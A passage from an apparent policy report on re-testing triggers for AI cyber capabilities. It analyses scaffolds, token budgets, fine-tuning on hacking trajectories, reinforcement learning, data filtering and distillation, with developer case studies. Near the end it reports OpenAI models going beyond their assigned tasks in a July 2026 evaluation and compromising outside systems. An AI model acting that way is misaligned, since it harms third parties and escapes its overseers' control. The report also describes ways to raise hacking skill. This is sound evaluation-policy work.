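Other groups have also found that larger budgets can improve results, within limits. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which tests agents on whole vulnerability tasks, found that extending the time from 30 to 60 minutes helped a lot and a further extension to 90 helped less. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), performance on Cybench rose with spending, though unevenly across models, while extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive benchmark. Scores therefore depend partly on the budget, and *CT0* (2026) goes as far as arguing that a Cybench result without a stated budget measures the budget as much as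 the model.

### Which lever moves the results most?

No published experiment separately varies the scaffold, tools and token budget of a current model. Which change helps most seems to depend on what the model lacks. On simulated networks in 2025, models could plan an attack but not carry it out reliably, and ready-made tools raised Sonnet 4's result from 3 networks to 37. Today's models handle a command line much better, and the clearest recent gains come from larger token budgets.

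The evidence on scaffolds is mixed. *SWE-Test* (2026) measured vulnerability discovery with two models, each in a neutral scaffold and in its developer's scaffold. Moving to the developer's scaffold raised Kimi-K2.6's score from 3.7% to 16.7% and Qwen3.7-Max's from zero to 13.3%. Kimi made more tool calls in the neutral scaffold, so greater activity does not explain its improvement.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the scaffold had almost no effect on success in software engineering. It ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. The variance of a yes-or-no result is at most 0.25, so these figures correspond to typical differences in success rate of no more than 3 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 between models. But the scaffold did affect token use. Kimi K3 used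 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

That difference matters when tokens are limited, because halving the tokens needed per task has much the same effect as doubling the budget. A comparison with large token budgets can therefore make a scaffold look unimportant when it would matter a lot to an attacker with a smaller budget.

The token budget deserves the most attention in a re-testing rule because its effect on current models is well documented, anyone who can pay can increase it, and developers' lists of change events tend to omit it. New tools can produce larger jumps, but only when they do something the model could not do itself.

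### Do stronger models need the scaffold less?

Better models may depend less on their scaffolds, in which case developers could worry less over time about scaffolds built by other people. Results from software engineering give this some support. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while scores for Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. High scores leave less room for differences, but this doesn't fully explain the narrower range, because the odds of success (successes divided by failures) also varied less. They were 2.3 times as high with the best scaffold as with the worst for the older model, and 1.3 times as high for the newer ones. However, the survey lists fewer scaffolds for the newer models, which would also narrow the range.

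Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a similar result in cyber. Anthropic tested the model on networks from the Incalmo study with an ordinary command line, leaving out the Incalmo layer because models had improved. The new model matched or beat its predecessors on almost every measure, and Anthropic concluded that specialised software becomes less necessary as models get better. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded in 2 of 5 trials with standard tools on a network modelled on the 2017 Equifax breach. The security expert Bruce Schneier drew attention to the result and wrote in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that models were improving faster than he had expected.

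Without Incalmo, no model in the test captured anything on five of the nine networks. Anthropic called this a critical gap in the model's ability to run an attack mostly by itself and thought it significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. Yet older and smaller models had succeeded on six to nine of ten networks with Incalmo. The test was reasonable evidence of what Sonnet 4.5 could do with a command line, but not of what it could do for someone who downloaded the Incalmo code.

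A controlled experiment outside cyber also contradicts the simple claim that more capable models depend less on their scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted this pattern before testing it on a benchmark of general assistant tasks. The prediction held only on the easiest level, and only in one version of the analysis. On harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained more from structured scaffolds than the weaker ones did. The choice of scaffold changed one model's score by up to 28 percentage points.

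These findings are consistent if a stronger model stops needing help on tasks that have become easy for it but still benefits from help on tasks at the edge of its ability. Dangerous-capability tests mostly measure performance on those harder tasks. Token budgets show no sign of mattering less as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reach higher scores at large budgets, solving harder tasks more consistently, and AISI found that recent models can make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. A developer that relaxes its rules on scaffolds as its models improve would therefore have reason to tighten its rules on token budgets.

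### Which changes should count?

If every prompt edit triggered a retest, testers would have to rerun everything each week. The experiments suggest better thresholds for retesting, which differ for changes to the scaffold, tools and token budget.

Token budgets are the easiest changes to set a trigger for because they are numbers. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so the success rate rises by an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, a 3.6-fold increase in the budget would use up a safety margin of 10 points. A developer with that margin could therefore set its trigger at three times the budget of the last full test, provided nothing else had changed. Models differ in how much they gain from larger budgets, so each developer would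 have to measure the rate for its own model. The budget should include tokens used in repeated attempts.

The work that new tools take over from the model matters more than the number of tools. The Incalmo results suggest that a single new tool should be a reason to retest if it completes a whole stage of an attack. Adding more small commands may change very little, since the version of Incalmo with 19 detailed tasks failed everywhere it was tested.

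Scaffold changes are harder to classify. Better memory and automatic retries after failure are good candidates for triggering a full test, because they let a model work productively for longer. For other scaffold changes, a developer could give the old and new scaffolds the same few dozen hands-on tasks and order a full test if the difference exceeds a set amount. The baseline should be the last full test, as in Google's change assessment, because small improvements add up, like Palisade's did over several weeks.

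Developers also change their testing scaffolds, and the resulting gains can look like progress in the model. Anthropic tested Sonnet 4 on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, and got a better result than the benchmark's creators had, although both used a $2 limit per trial. The company suspects that its scaffold and looser token limits made the difference. It could still compare Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4 fairly because it ran both in the new setup.

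### Scaffolds built after release

A developer's list of change events covers changes the developer makes. Researchers built EnIGMA, Palisade's agent and Incalmo using models that were already available, so the developer's own records would not have changed when each appeared.

If people reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can still respond by watching for unusual use, limiting how long an agent runs and strengthening safeguards. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. AISI found that recent open models perform on cyber tasks like closed models released four to seven months earlier. A scaffold that works with a leading closed model may therefore work with a freely available one within months, particularly if its performance depends as little on the choice of model as Incalmo's did.

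Scaffolds are also becoming easier to build without specialist skills. Qwen improved its own workflow in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes a stronger model building the scaffold for a weaker one. The stronger model receives a sample of the tasks, analyses the failures and revises the scaffold until performance stops improving. Access to these capabilities can also widen without any new software. AISI points out that as tokens get cheaper, more people can afford the budgets at which the capabilities appear.

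Developers could also treat such releases as triggers, as AISI suggests. A developer might run each prominent new public scaffold on a fixed set of tasks and repeat the full test when one clearly outperforms the developer's own scaffold. This check would cost little compared with a full test, but it could only happen after a scaffold's release and would miss scaffolds that attackers keep private.

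### Can the first test cover later scaffolds?

The alternative is to elicit the model's capabilities so thoroughly at the first test that later scaffolds add little. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has stopped. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on the same principle, by checking when extra tokens no longer enable the model to solve harder tasks.

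Testers also have to decide how much to spend. Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In AISI's data and Irregular's, this figure falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as failing runs waste more tokens. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for routine testing, but it doesn't show the limit of the model's capability, since an attacker who expects to steal millions would willingly pay several times the most efficient price.

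Testers cannot anticipate every scaffold, and no single scaffold shows everything a model can do with the existing ones. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, found that scaffolds with similar scores failed on different tasks. Picking the best scaffold for each task would have given both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 a perfect score. If the same is true of hacking tasks, a model's score with its best single scaffold understates what a person could do by running the model with several.

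One response is therefore to test with several scaffolds and count a task as solved if any of them solves it. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) describes software that runs different scaffolds on the same cyber challenges, with the same model and budget per challenge. The combined score is reasonable for targets that allow repeated attempts, because an attacker can try every scaffold. For other targets it may be too generous, because the attacker does not know beforehand which scaffold will work.

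Another reply is that testers need only estimate an upper limit on how much a future scaffold could add, without predicting its design. Known gains vary too widely to give a usable limit, from a few percentage points to 34 more networks out of 40. A test might provide one if testers supplied ready-made tools for every stage of an attack, better than those an outsider is likely to have, and checked whether the model could combine them. If the model fails, the missing ability is probably in its own planning, and new tools alone are unlikely to make it dangerous. If it succeeds, replacing one tool at a time with the model's own work would show which abilities are missing. Singer and colleagues replaced tools in this way with Sonnet 3.5 on three networks. The model failed on all three when it had to do every task itself, but for some kinds of task it could take over from one conventional program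 and still succeed.

Neither reply removes the need to test again, but they make it less likely that the next public scaffold will be much better than the one used in the last full test. Developers can anticipate only so much in cyber, because all ten models tested on AISI's hacking challenges were still improving when their budget reached 50 million tokens. If a developer publishes the scaffold, tools and budget along with its result, outsiders at least have a way to tell when the result is out of date.

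## Experiments that change the model through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or data filtering

A little more training can make a model much better at hacking, even if the developer keeps the scaffold and token budget fixed. This training can be so short that the rounded compute total doesn't change. Developers can also try to remove hacking skill by filtering the training data, but the best-documented attempt left most of the skill intact.

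### Fine-tuning on recorded hacking sessions

Fine-tuning for hacking usually relies on trajectories, which are records of a model working through a challenge command by command. Collecting them normally requires a working copy of every target. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by generating trajectories from 6,188 write-ups of past competitions. One copy of the open model DeepSeek-V3 played the competitor. A second copy, which had the write-up, simulated the computer's responses and gave small hints when the competitor got stuck. The researchers kept 9,464 successful trajectories and trained several open models on them in two passes.

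One of these models, Qwen3-32B, solved 71 of 323 challenges from three hands-on benchmarks before the training and 108 after it. It went from solving 60 to 75 of the 91 high-school challenges, from 9 to 26 of the 192 university ones and from 2 to 7 of the 40 professional ones.

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same researchers then built working copies of 658 challenges. Training on 486 trajectories from these real targets was enough for Qwen3-32B to solve 103 challenges.

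No trajectory was longer than 32,768 tokens, so two passes over Cyber-Zero's 9,464 trajectories come to at most 620 million tokens, and two passes over CTF-Dojo's 486 come to at most 32 million. Alibaba says it pretrained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Processing a token takes roughly the same compute in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so Cyber-Zero added at most about 17 millionths of the original compute, and CTF-Dojo added less than one millionth. A developer could repeat the Cyber-Zero training about 58,000 times before a 2× rule triggered a new test.

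Counting training examples would not work much better. CTF-Dojo used a twentieth as many as Cyber-Zero and produced almost the same gain. There was no obvious safe amount either, since the 32B model's score rose almost in a straight line as the number of trajectories grew from zero to 486. (A smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, gained nothing from the first 100.)

Cyber-Zero also gives a reason for caution in using coding benchmarks to measure changes in capability. SWE-agent-LM-32B, a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned for software engineering, solved 12.7% of the hacking challenges, against 23.2% for a Qwen model of the same size without that training. Zhuo and colleagues suspect overfitting, and a smaller version failed to follow basic instructions, so some of the loss probably came from how the model responded rather than from weaker security skills. Still, a developer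 who looked only at coding scores would have misjudged the direction of the change.

### Larger models in 2026

Fine-tuning also helped models much bigger than Qwen3-32B. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters. They tested it on CyberGym, where a model receives a description of a real flaw and the program's code, and must produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. With an hour per task, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 58.1%.

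In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models for defence. They planted 1,034 flaws in real C and C++ projects, recorded stronger and weaker models repairing them, and trained student models on the successful repairs. They trained an adapter, a small add-on to the weights, on a single Nvidia H200 chip. Repairing a flaw is a different task from exploiting it, but the experiment shows that training on one chip can substantially improve a model's security work.

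| Experiment | Model | Training | Hands-on test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero | Qwen3-32B | 9,464 trajectories, two passes | 323 hacking challenges | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | 486 trajectories, two passes | The same 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| CyberFactory | Qwen 3.5, 397B | Three passes on 256 GPUs | CyberGym | 29.6% | 58.1% |
| CyberForge | Gemma 4 31B | Adapter, three passes on one H200 | 150 repair tasks | 58.0% | 72.7% |

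Small groups can do this too. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) comes from an independent team of seven, who trained three models on 164,269 trajectories and report average improvements of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on hacking challenges. When a model's weights are public, the original developer may learn of fine-tuning late or never, as with the scaffolds in the previous section.

A change-event rule covers fine-tuning by the developer if its list includes short runs as well as major ones. A capability delta detects the fine-tuning if the benchmarks include hands-on security tasks. The effect on a knowledge screen is less clear. Training on competition write-ups might raise quiz scores, because the write-ups contain many facts, but Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo report only hands-on results. CyberFactory's training data included security questions and answers, but Yang and colleagues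 left testing on such questions to future work.

### How reinforcement learning enters the compute count

Fine-tuning of this kind is cheap. Reinforcement learning can be very expensive, and developers have been spending more on it. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at pretraining scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's latest model as Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", used for reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. Moonshot does not give the amount, so outsiders cannot work out post-training's share of the total training compute.

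In principle, the operations used in reinforcement learning count towards training compute like any others. They are easy to undercount because the model generates many attempts in each round before the training process adjusts the weights. If a developer logs these attempts as ordinary use, the training total omits much of the compute.

Even a correct compute total may not trigger a repeat test. Suppose pretraining took 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning took 5. The developer then restarts from the same pretrained model and uses 50 units for reinforcement learning, ten times as much. The total rises from 105 to 150, or by a factor of 1.43. A 2× rule would not trigger a test until reinforcement learning reached 110 units, more than pretraining, and a 4× rule would not trigger one until it reached 320.

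In this example, all operations count as equally useful. Effective compute is meant to correct for that, but it requires a conversion rate between reinforcement learning compute and pretraining compute, and that rate varies by skill. Anthropic's and Google's early rules avoided this problem by using time limits for post-training instead.

A developer could keep a separate count of reinforcement-learning compute, which in the example would show a tenfold increase. Moonshot AI says its training now gives stable, predictable returns for each addition of this compute. If that also holds for hacking, running a full test each time the count doubles would be a reasonable rule. No one has published how much hacking skill a doubling adds, so the developer would have to measure it in its own runs.

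### Skill without new facts

Reinforcement learning should change what a model can do more than what it knows. A hacking challenge usually ends in success or failure, so the training process gets at most one bit of information from an attempt that may have run to thousands of tokens. That bit can reinforce a strategy the model already tries occasionally, but it is a very slow way to teach the contents of a security handbook. Training on text teaches this faster because the model has something to learn from at every word.

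The available experiments fit this account. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) trained an agent on automatically generated code-breaking tasks, then tested it on tasks it had not seen. The share it solved within eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, its success rate per attempt would have risen from about 5% to about 23%. Because the test tasks were new, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement, although the agent may have learned general facts about ciphers during training.

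*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes Pentest-R1, a system that its developers trained first on recorded demonstrations and then by having it act in a live environment. When they left out the live stage, performance dropped substantially. The survey attributes this drop to the loss of rewards from the environment, which lead agents to find attack sequences that no human demonstration contains.

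Neither result includes a measurement of stored knowledge before and after the change, which is the comparison needed to evaluate a knowledge screen. The closest evidence comes from the pair of Alias Robotics models, whose hands-on scores rose while their quiz scores did not. A developer planning a large reinforcement-learning run should expect a quiz to detect little of its effect. The run itself is a change event, and hands-on benchmarks can measure its effect.

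### What Moonshot's filter removed

Moonshot found that Kimi's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training increased. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

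Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The company's in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

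The new training added 57 points, and the filter removed about a sixth of that gain. The filter's true effect may be even smaller. The published scores, including 85.7% for a rival model from DeepSeek, match 7, 17, 18 and 19 successes out of 21, which suggests that the test had 21 tasks or some multiple of 21. If it had 21, the filter reduced the score by only two tasks, a gap that chance could easily produce. The ten-task rise from K3 to the released model is much harder to attribute to chance.

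AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) supports the view that a great deal of skill remained. The released model matched Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Neither model completed the hardest network. The release is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim, which was to avoid pushing openly available models past what closed ones could already do, not to make the model harmless.

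A better outside check would be to test K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws described earlier. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a score of 32% for K3 on it, so a comparison would show how much of the 48-point rise appears outside Moonshot's own benchmark.

Whether a re-testing rule triggers a new test here depends on the baseline. The released model looks weaker than the otherwise identical model trained without the filter, so a developer might take the filter as a reason to skip a test. But the released model looks far more dangerous than K3, the previous release.

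General coding scores would not have given much warning. On Moonshot AI's internal benchmark of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3. A capability-delta trigger set at ten points on that benchmark would not have fired, although the exploit score rose by nearly five times that amount. Moonshot reports gains in every subject, so a trigger that covered many benchmarks might have fired on a different one. A change-event rule would have required a test as soon as the company planned the new post-training run, with or without the filter.

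### Why a filtered model can look safe on a quiz

The most thorough experiment on filtering concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, leaving out documents related to biological threats. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and were slow to regain it, even when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat text over as many as 10,000 training steps. Filtering did not make them noticeably worse at unrelated subjects. But when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the models could use it.

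A filtered model could therefore score badly on a quiz without notes or web access, and a developer relying on the quiz would then skip full testing of it. But an attacker would give the same model a browser, the target's source code and a public database of known flaws. If the model's general reasoning and coding skills were intact, it could look up much of what the filter had removed.

Cyber may be more exposed to this problem than biology because much of the relevant information is public and a model can test an idea within seconds by running code. Moonshot's exploit test supplies the source code and a hint, which may be one reason the filter made so little difference.

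Nobody appears to have shown the whole effect for cyber, though. That would require a filtered model that scores low on a quiz but high on hands-on tests, compared with an otherwise identical unfiltered model. The accounts of Moonshot's experiment by Maier and Constantin give exploit scores for the two versions but no quiz scores. The filtered Kimi might well have done fine on a quiz too, because although Moonshot cut data from mid-training and reinforcement learning, it built K3.1 Pro on K3, whose pretraining was already complete and presumably included ordinary security text.

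The biology result also doesn't show that a filter would resist fine-tuning for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues' models had never seen the missing facts, whereas Kimi kept most of its hacking skill. CTF-Dojo improved Qwen3 with at most 32 million tokens, a tenth of the amount the biology models resisted. Anyone with Kimi's weights and enough hardware could try similar fine-tuning, probably without setting off any of Moonshot's triggers.

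### What a student model gets from its teacher

Most of the fine-tuning experiments above are also distillation, because the trajectories came from a different model. Wei and colleagues, whose $36 attacker had no outside help, also trained a model on its own successes, without a teacher.

In CyberForge, Lbath and colleagues used the same recipe to train Gemma 4 31B once on its own successful repairs and once on those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Training on its own repairs raised the model's score from 58.0% to 64.7%, while training on the stronger teacher's repairs raised it to 72.7%, close to the teacher's own 74.0%. The two students differ by only 12 of 150 tasks, so some of the difference may be due to chance, and the two smaller Gemma models gained about as much from either teacher. Any extra gain from the stronger teacher was not visible in the student's compute record.

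Adding the teacher to the record does not solve the problem. In a hypothetical case, a student model took 10²⁵ operations to train and its teacher took 10²⁶. The teacher has 100 billion active parameters and generates a billion tokens of examples, using about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

| What the developer counts | Student's total compared with before |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | About 1.00× |
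| Also the compute for writing the examples | About 1.00× |
| Also the compute for training the teacher | 11× |

The first two figures leave out what the teacher had learned, while the third counts all of it, including languages and subjects that never appear in the examples. In theory, the efficiency factor in effective compute should cover the benefit, since examples from a strong teacher are better data, but a developer would have to test the student to find out how much better.

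A student model can also score higher than its teacher. The teacher in CyberFactory, an open model called GLM 5.2, scored 43.3% on CyberGym. Yang and colleagues gave it a written procedure for analysing flaws, which raised its score to 46.5% even with 15 minutes per task instead of an hour. The student learned the procedure into its weights by training on the teacher's successes, and it scored 58.1% without being shown the procedure itself. One likely reason for the higher score is that the training data left out the teacher's failures.

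This weakens OpenAI's presumption that a model distilled from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. The presumption is reasonable for a small student model meant to cost less to run, but much less so for a strong student trained on selected, verified successes in security tasks.

Companies also distill models made by other companies. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model, according to Fortune (2026). In a disputed case, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder sees K3's comparatively weak exploit results as some support for the accusation. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could training on less in-house data. A model trained on another model's general answers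 learns little about exploits if those answers rarely contain any.

If distillation works this way, a student can match its teacher on general benchmarks but have much weaker cyber skills or, as in CyberFactory, much stronger ones. A capability delta based on general scores would be a poor guide in both cases. A change-event rule would cover distillation if its list included training on another model's outputs, which the student's developer always knows about but the teacher's developer may not.

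## What developers found when they tested: cases from 2025 and 2026

The experiments so far mostly changed one thing at a time, whereas a developer preparing a release usually changes several at once, tests the result and publishes some of the scores. These records are the closest thing to a real-world trial of re-testing triggers. However, developers rarely publish training compute, so outsiders cannot tell whether a 2× or 4× rule would have required a re-test. Developers also write more about versions whose scores jumped than about versions whose scores stayed about the same, so it is easier to find cases where a trigger would have missed a capability gain than cases where it would have called for an unnecessary test.

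### Two verdicts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

GPT-5 solved 27% of OpenAI's hacking challenges in August 2025. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming jobs, solved 76%, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). The new model also passed all four of the older simulated network scenarios for which OpenAI lists a result, after GPT-5 had failed them all. It passed two of four new scenarios and part of a third.

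OpenAI thought one of the main causes was that the model could keep working longer. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hacking tools produce long logs that soon fill it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max uses a method called compaction to carry its work over into a fresh window. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows per task in these tests.

Irregular tested the same finished model and reached a different conclusion, judging it similar to GPT-5 and perhaps slightly weaker. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. Irregular's testers had the scaffolding for compaction but not enough time to experiment with it, so they didn't make full use of it.

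The two organisations used different challenges, so compaction may not explain the whole disagreement. Still, a developer re-testing with its old scaffold could easily have concluded that the re-test was a false alarm. OpenAI's internal safety panel evidently saw the problem, because it recommended making sure that outside testers bring out enough of a model's ability, and it asked for harder cyber tests.

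A three-month limit would have prompted a retest at about the right time, but a six-month limit would not. A list of change events would have prompted one if it included new models or new scaffolds. It is less clear that a capability delta would have. OpenAI reports only "modest improvement" on its tests of whether a model could speed up AI research, several of which are programming tasks. The baseline for that comparison may be a newer model than GPT-5, which would make the contrast with the hacking scores less striking. Still, a developer watching only those programming tests would have had little warning that hacking scores would jump from 27% to 76%.

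The model's jump in scores on OpenAI's tests overstates its practical danger, and OpenAI did not rate it High. On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, the model still made too many mistakes for an attacker who needs to work consistently and avoid notice. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI's Fouad Matin called the ability to work for long periods the "forcing function" behind the company's warning, but said defenders would easily catch the resulting brute-force attacks.

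### Testing every model by default

In December 2025, OpenAI said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cyber capability. Its framework already called for automated tests on every covered release, so the main change was that OpenAI would now start from this assumption. It would prepare the safeguards and look for evidence either way, without waiting for a sign that a model might be dangerous.

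Testing every new model is an alternative to using a trigger. Developers don't have to estimate effective compute or decide how large a change requires a new test, and no release goes untested because its gains came from an unexpected source.

OpenAI applied the policy to its next few releases. It tested GPT-5.2-Codex and rated it below High, but predicted that a model would cross the threshold soon. The next release, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the "canary thresholds" on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests.

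A capability-change trigger might well have missed GPT-5.3-Codex, the release at which OpenAI changed its rating. The model only matched its predecessor on the hacking challenges, and it scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87%. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks three times each, so three percentage points is about three attempts out of 102, well within the range of chance. A rule that required a five-point rise would not have fired on either test. The third test, which uses simulated networks, could have shown a larger change.

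A fixed delta does not account for how close the model already was to the threshold. A three-point gain matters much more for a model just below the threshold than for one far below it. Testing every model avoids this problem because testers compare each result with the threshold itself.

Testing this often puts a constant load on the testers. OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex card on February 5, 2026, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) followed four weeks later. The most thorough kind of test can take nearly that long. Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval suggests that teams will keep to such a schedule by testing less well.

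OpenAI reduced its testing work by carrying the High cyber rating forward to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first general-purpose model to get the safeguards tied to that rating. It still ran tests on the model.

Default testing also depends on what counts as a new model. Adding compaction to a model released months ago, or letting users run it for ten times as long, does not create a new model. A policy of testing every release therefore covers changes in training well but changes in use poorly, unless the developer also makes changes in use a trigger for testing.

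### An alarm that has already gone off

Google sets an alert threshold, which it calls an early warning, slightly before each critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks AI companies' published documents.

Google DeepMind designed the threshold to cover the gap between tests. A model below it can wait for the next scheduled test, but one above it might become dangerous before then, so the developer should test sooner, add protections early or do both. ConductAtlas reports that Google's mitigations remained active.

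An alert of this kind works only once, because later versions will probably also score above the threshold, whether they have barely changed or are much stronger. Google would then have to move the threshold, test every version or act as though the model had reached the critical level. OpenAI chose the last option with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Claude Mythos Preview and untrained skill

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model from February. Both models tried to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

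Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the benchmark version of this test, in which a model makes 250 attempts starting from 50 types of crash. The engine ran without the browser's sandbox and some other defences. Almost every success used the same two flaws, so the 181 successes represent far fewer distinct attacks. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It used four flaws in total, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

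In another comparison, Anthropic tested models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash a model could cause at each one, from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control of the program (tier 5). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten programs that had all their security updates.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a list of change events that included only security training would have missed the largest jump in cyber capability on record at the time. Some doubt remains, because training on ordinary programming includes a lot of debugging, which is similar to finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not publish enough about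 the training data to show how similar the two were in this case.

The general explanation does fit the other scores. A forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview*, compares the published results. On SWE-bench Pro, the software engineering benchmark, the score rose from 53.4% to 77.8%, which would have triggered a retest under a ten-point threshold. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the score rose from 91.3% to 94.6%. GPQA Diamond doesn't cover security, and neither company published security quiz results for any of the releases here, but the small rise suggests that a leading model's score on a question-and-answer security test might also have changed little.

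Anthropic also tracked general ability over time with its own version of Epoch AI's index. It fitted one straight line to the scores of its best models up to a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date chosen. Any ratio above 1 would count as an acceleration, but the uncertainty was large because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model's ability precisely.

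Anthropic attributes the acceleration to specific advances by its human researchers and keeps the details private. Such advances make a compute increment awkward to apply, because the developer must estimate the efficiency gain from a method that nobody has used at full scale before.

A three-month testing interval would have been too slow to require a new test before Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, because Opus 4.6 dated from the same month. Signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable in general, and Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before allowing wide internal use. Carlini and colleagues describe about a month of work on finding vulnerabilities before the announcement. Anthropic gives no date for its first full cyber test, so it is unclear whether that test came before internal use.

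Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners because of this discovery. It notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The policy does not list cyber among its risks, but Anthropic tested for cyber capabilities anyway and so found the danger.

### What July 2026 adds on scale and reasoning effort

During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models went beyond their assigned tasks and compromised outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one internal research model drove most of this activity, and describes that model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's released model.

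If scale means training compute, a 2× rule with GPT-5.6 Sol as the baseline would not have triggered a test. But OpenAI doesn't define scale, and it could mean the number of parameters, in which case the research model might have had much more reinforcement learning than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI started reinforcement learning runs for several research models in May and June. A rule that counted each such run as a change event would have required a test before July. A rule tied to public release would not have covered the model, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

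The activity came mainly from agents with very high reasoning effort, which wrote far more intermediate reasoning than usual. Runs of the same model can therefore differ greatly in what they attempt, and a test at normal effort would have been a poor guide to this activity. The evidence is less controlled than AISI's budget experiments, but it comes from a developer's own routine work.

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may have no solution. A tester who keeps raising the token budget until the score levels off will use much of that budget on tasks like these, where the score stays at zero however many tokens the model uses. The capability delta on these tasks is also zero, even if the model has begun to behave quite differently.

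### Astra, from suspicion to a rating

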